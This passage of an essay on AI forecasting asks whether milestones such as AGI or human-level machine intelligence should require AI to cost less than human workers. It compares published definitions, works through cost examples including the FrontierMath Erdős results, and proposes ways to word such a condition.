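Memory also limits the number of copies. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 30,000 of them have 2.4 million gigabytes. If each copy needs 20 gigabytes to keep track of a long task, at most 120,000 copies fit, and storing the model itself lowers that number. Chips also tend to spend more time waiting for data when they generate text than when they train a model. If they achieved 10% of their maximum speed instead of 40%, the number of copies would fall from 600,000 to 150,000. Providers can reduce these problems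 by having many copies share each reading of the model's parameters, but this works less well when each copy needs a lot of memory.

The developer also needs its chips to serve customers, run experiments and train its next model. Davidson assumes that the share of the world's computing used to run AI for software research will rise to at most about 20%. If the same share applied to this developer, the number of workers would fall from 21,600 to 4,320. The superhuman-coder definition in the *AI 2027* forecasts is based on a smaller share, 5% of a company's computing budget.

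Copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses. Many copies are useful for separate jobs, such as answering customers, but less useful on a single research problem such as METR's speedrun, where they may all try the same ideas.

Some changes would raise the number. A distilled model with a tenth of the parameters could do roughly ten times as much work on the same chips if it were good enough and used no more tokens. Developers also keep buying chips after training.

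The number of AI copies that can run at once can matter as much to a buyer as the cost of running each one. At the rate in the example, replacing a million office workers would take about 1.4 million chips. Until those chips are built, scarcity can keep the price of AI work close to the workers' pay. A forecaster who converts runtime compute into $3.47 an hour could therefore estimate the provider's cost correctly but expect buyers to get that price several years too early.

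## Whether a milestone should include a cost condition

Several of the best-known definitions of advanced AI don't require it to be as cheap as human workers. AI can meet these definitions while still being far too expensive to replace anyone. Whether omitting a cost condition is a mistake depends on what the milestone is for.

### Definitions that leave out cost

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Economically valuable" describes the work and sets no limit on what the machines may cost. Most readers would take "outperform" to be about the quality or speed of the work, though someone could argue that a machine that does a $50 job for $5,000 doesn't outperform anybody. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a shorter definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention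 work at all. Both definitions may now matter less to the company, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has published new principles with less emphasis on AGI.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Müller and Bostrom asked by what year such a machine would "exist", so a single machine in a laboratory would meet the definition, whatever it cost to run. The 2016 researcher survey adapted this definition and added the cost condition.

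A few months after the 2016 survey, Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed 200 AI experts using the older wording, which has no cost condition. Their median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061, the same year as in the 2016 survey, which had a cost condition and a higher standard. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 2040 under the same wording as Walsh's. The choice of respondents and the date of the survey therefore seem to have mattered more than whether the definition mentioned cost. But Walsh's respondents chose from a short list of years, so the exact match is probably a coincidence.

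The forecasting site Metaculus relies on specific tests instead of professions. Metaculus (2023) asks when a "weakly general" AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", which doesn't require anyone to sell it. A harder question concerns the first general AI system, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its criteria. One system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person;
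- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions;
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test and 90% on average;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

None of these criteria limits cost, and a single demonstration is enough to pass the conversation and car tests. Two of the criteria indirectly restrict computing. A system that needed an hour for each reply would fail the conversation test, and the first-answer rule stops a developer from submitting many programs and counting only the best. But the developer can still spend more by using more chips at once or having the model reason at length before it answers.

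The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, by contrast, sets a limit of five times the human cost. It also requires the system to be commercially available, which would exclude a system that a company keeps for itself, like the o3 preview that OpenAI never sold. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) sets a stricter cost limit, defining AGI as AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less".

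A cost condition can also be applied to forecasts made without one. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots well-known researchers' forecasts on one chart, under the definition "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". The post acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely, so readers can't tell which dates take cost into account.

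### A $10,000-an-hour expert

A hypothetical system does every job, including physical work, as well as the best human experts, but costs $10,000 for each hour of human work it does. The table compares this cost with what each definition allows, using the US average of $54 an hour as the human cost. The last column assumes that the system's cost falls tenfold a year.

| Definition | Cost limit per human-hour | Does the system meet it? | Years until it does |
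|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | None | Yes | 0 |
| Müller and Bostrom | None | Yes | 0 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | None | Yes | 0 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $270 | No | 1.6 |
| HLMI in the researcher survey | Below $54 | No | 2.3 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's factor of five makes the date about eight months earlier than parity would. A cost condition would delay the milestone much longer if the system's cost were mostly machinery. At the 1.2-fold annual decline that analysts forecast for humanoid robots, the cost would take almost 29 years to fall from $10,000 to $54.

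### The case for a cost condition

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI has broad effects on jobs, wages and growth only if people use it for a large share of their work.
2. People use AI that widely only if it costs less than having a person do the work.
3. A milestone meant to mark those broad effects should therefore require AI to cost less than people.

Replacing 1,000 full-time workers with the $10,000-an-hour system would cost $18 billion a year, compared with about $97 million for the workers. Such a system could be famous and still leave employment almost unchanged. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, their entry to the Open Philanthropy contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) imagine AI that is as intelligent as people, advises governments, writes best-selling books and goes on every space mission, but needs enormous computing power. They call this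 AGI, but not *transformative* AGI, because it can't take over work in bulk.

The premise that broad effects require wide use is true of work that must be repeated for every customer, such as cutting hair or driving a taxi. It is less true of ideas. If designing a much better battery with an expensive AI system cost $100 million, factories could then copy the design for almost nothing, and the effects would reach everyone who buys a battery, even if AI were used only for the design.

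The premise that wide use requires a price below the human one also has exceptions. Some buyers will pay more when no worker is available, as when a sailor falls ill in the middle of an ocean. But workers are already available for most paid work, so these cases probably wouldn't transform the economy.

A price just below the human one may also be too high for many buyers. Many parents who can't afford a tutor at $40 an hour couldn't afford an AI tutor at $39 either, but they might buy one at $2. In this market, most of the effect of AI tutoring would come well after it matched the human price.

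Even if both premises hold, they show only that low cost is necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also require enough chips, electricity and robots to deploy AI at scale, and no war or regulation that stops it. Anyone who adds a cost condition because expensive AI won't change the economy has the same reason to add these conditions. A milestone could instead track the effects directly, for example by measuring the share of all paid work that machines do. However, that measure would give little warning, and it would depend on laws and habits as well as technology. A cost condition is a reasonable compromise because it depends mostly on the technology and would be met before most of the effects occur.

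### The case against

#### A few expensive systems may be enough

AI might not have to be cheap to be useful for scientific discovery, military planning and AI research. Running one copy of the $10,000-an-hour system continuously would cost about $88 million a year, and a government or a large AI company could easily afford several. If one copy found a way to disable another country's power grid, the damage would be the same even if the copy cost more than a human expert.

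Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide threats to humanity's survival into exceptional feats an AI needs to perform only once, such as designing a deadly virus, and harms from AI doing ordinary work in bulk. They say cost is irrelevant to the one-time feats, and they apply the contest's definition to the bulk work. But the contest's stated interest was the threat to human existence, and its cost condition excludes any system that costs more than human workers, even one that could be among the most dangerous. The organisers partly allowed for this by also accepting entries about related concepts.

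The reply is that an expensive system matters little if it is only as good as people. Suppose an AI company has $1 billion to spend on research and its engineers cost $1 million a year each. It can hire 1,000 engineers for a year or buy about 56 engineer-years of work from the expensive system, so it should hire the engineers. A few expensive systems would therefore matter only if they could do things people can't, work much faster than people, or work where their owner can't find people to trust. Definitions such as Müller and Bostrom's don't require any of this, so a milestone based on them could be reached with few consequences.

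If prices fall quickly, even an expensive system that matches experts is a useful warning that a cheap one is only a few years away.

#### The condition is hard to judge

Anyone judging whether a milestone with a cost condition has been met has to choose a human wage, which may fall as machines compete with people, and a price for the machine's work, which may be subsidised or unpublished. Leaving out the cost condition avoids these problems.

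Leaving out the cost condition doesn't make the rest of the definition clear. Müller and Bostrom wrote afterwards that they perhaps should have said whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in. One expert told them that he or she couldn't say what a "typical human" is. Metaculus avoids such questions by using tests, but a system could pass all of them and still be unable to do most jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, so majority opinion settles borderline cases, as it would for a definition with a cost condition.

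#### A short lag leaves it little to do

If AI becomes cheaper than people within months of matching them, as it did on some puzzles, a cost condition hardly changes the date of the milestone and adds a phrase that survey respondents may misread.

But nobody knows in advance that the lag between machines being able to do human work and doing it more cheaply will be short, and a cost condition matters most to people who expect a long lag. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 16% chance that running costs will fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work by 2043, assuming that developers have already found the right algorithms and training methods. This is the lowest of the ten probabilities they multiply to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Leaving out the cost condition and keeping the other probabilities unchanged would raise the result to 2.5%.

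They are pessimistic largely because they estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. At 10^20 FLOP per second, the chips in the earlier example would cost $625,000 for each human-hour. They allow that AI could need far less computation than the brain. Still, someone who starts from Carlsmith's estimate would expect the cost condition to cause little or no delay for work that needs no robot.

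### Open mathematics problems

When no human has done a task, there is no wage to compare with the cost of AI. For example, FrontierMath Erdős, a test published in September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

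Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system must prove or disprove conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so checking costs almost nothing. It reports that five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247, and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose to five.

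The cost of a solution depends on which attempts one counts:

| What one counts | Spending | Conjectures solved | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | $47 to $1,384 per attempt | 5 | Same as the attempt |
| The benchmark run | About $20,000 | 2 | About $10,000 |
| All attempts | More than $220,000 | 5 | More than $44,000 |

Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that $10,000 may be a modest price for solving an important open problem. That seems right if the alternative is paying a mathematician $100 an hour, since $10,000 would buy only 100 hours. But nobody knows how many hours a person would need. Some of these problems had already gone unsolved for decades despite attempts by many mathematicians.

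No method of estimating the human cost works well. Erdős offered cash prizes for some of his problems, but he based the amounts on how important or difficult he thought the problems were, and a prize goes only to whoever succeeds. If twenty mathematicians each spend 100 hours on a problem with a $500 prize, their time costs $200,000 at $100 an hour. Another option is the human cost per success, but that is infinite for a problem no human has solved, so AI would be cheaper at any price and the cost condition would exclude nothing.

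The test also requires every step in code, whereas mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians to read. OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages as an ordinary proof but 1.2 million lines in Lean. A fair comparison would either exclude the cost of this translation or require people to do it too. It would also count the time experts need to understand the AI's proofs, which they have only begun to do.

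A cost limit can exclude a correct proof for an arbitrary reason. GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931, probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed, for what looked like little more than $200. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom had measured its spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices turned out to be about twice as high, which raised the cost to $405. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore excluded the proof from the official score, which would otherwise have been three.

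For a milestone about scientific discovery, solving these problems matters more than solving them within $300. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom note that announcements of AI solutions often omit how many attempts and how much computing the solutions took. Without those figures, a cost condition might be impossible to apply, even though mathematicians can build on the results immediately.

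A budget limit is still useful for comparing models, which is why the test has one. Without it, a developer could improve a model's score just by spending more.

### Cheaper but slightly worse

The survey wording excludes AI that costs very little but makes a few more mistakes than a person, though employers may well prefer such a system.

Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document and makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. An AI system charges $2 and makes one in 3%. If a serious mistake costs *X* dollars, the AI is the better choice when

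$2 + 0.03*X* < $100 + 0.01*X*

which is true if *X* is less than $4,900. A hotel that needs its menu translated should use the AI, and a company with a $10 million contract should use the person. Most translators might lose their work to AI without the task ever counting towards HLMI.

Whether an AI system that is cheap but not as good as the best workers meets a milestone depends on the milestone's standard of quality. Müller and Bostrom require a system to perform only as well as a typical human, so one that is slightly worse than the best translators could still pass. A system that outperformed 80% of professionals at a hundredth of their cost would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th-percentile test, even though employers now pay full wages to the professionals it outperforms.

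A definition could replace "better and more cheaply" with the single requirement that a machine's total cost, including the cost of its mistakes, be lower than a person's. This fits how a sensible buyer would choose, but someone would have to put a price on every kind of mistake. For tasks such as surgery, a minimum standard of quality is probably easier to agree on.

### How to draft the condition

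A dollar cap is the simplest option. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use $25 per human-hour, including inference, any robot bodies, and a share of the cost of training. They chose a figure above what 90% of people earn, presumably worldwide, because they didn't want their forecast to depend on a technicality. But the average wage at private employers in the United States is more than $25 an hour, so a machine that cost $30 per human-hour would fail their test even though it was cheaper than the average American worker.

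A cap also needs a date for its prices and a rule for inflation. Its definition should specify whether failed attempts count, since including them raised the cost of an Erdős solution from hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands. A cap on tokens avoids revisions like the one that excluded the 1931 conjecture. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a limit of one million output tokens per attempt on another set of open problems. But tokens cost more from a large model than from a small one, so two systems can stay within the same limit at very different costs.

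The condition can also be a multiple of a wage, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. A multiple of five includes systems that some buyers would already pay extra for, perhaps because they are faster than people. It also gives some warning before machines become as cheap as human workers. But the institute doesn't say whose wage counts as the cost of "equivalent human labor". A clearer definition would specify the occupation, country and year, such as five times what US employers paid for an hour of a translator's work in 2026, adjusted for inflation.

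The third option is to ask for separate dates. *What to do if you take AGI seriously* distinguishes four milestones that people often confuse, and only one of them, the replacement of most cognitive labor, requires an "acceptable cost". A survey could do something similar with two questions:

1. In what year will an AI system first do this task as well as a typical professional, at a cost of up to $10 million?
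2. In what year will US firms first be able to buy the same quality of work from AI for no more than $54 per human-hour in 2026 dollars, counting failed attempts and checking?

Asking both questions is probably the best option where there is room. A government worried about dangerous abilities can use the first date, and one planning for unemployment can use the second. The gap between the dates is the respondent's estimate of the lag to cost parity. For any task that a person does for less than $10 million, the second date can't be earlier than the first, so researchers can spot respondents who misread the questions. But respondents must do twice as much work, or each question gets half as many answers.

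The first question has a limit of $10 million because "at any cost" would be too easy to meet. In Lean, where software checks proofs automatically, a program that tried every possible proof in order would eventually find one for any conjecture that has a proof. Without a cost limit, that program would count as able to do mathematics.
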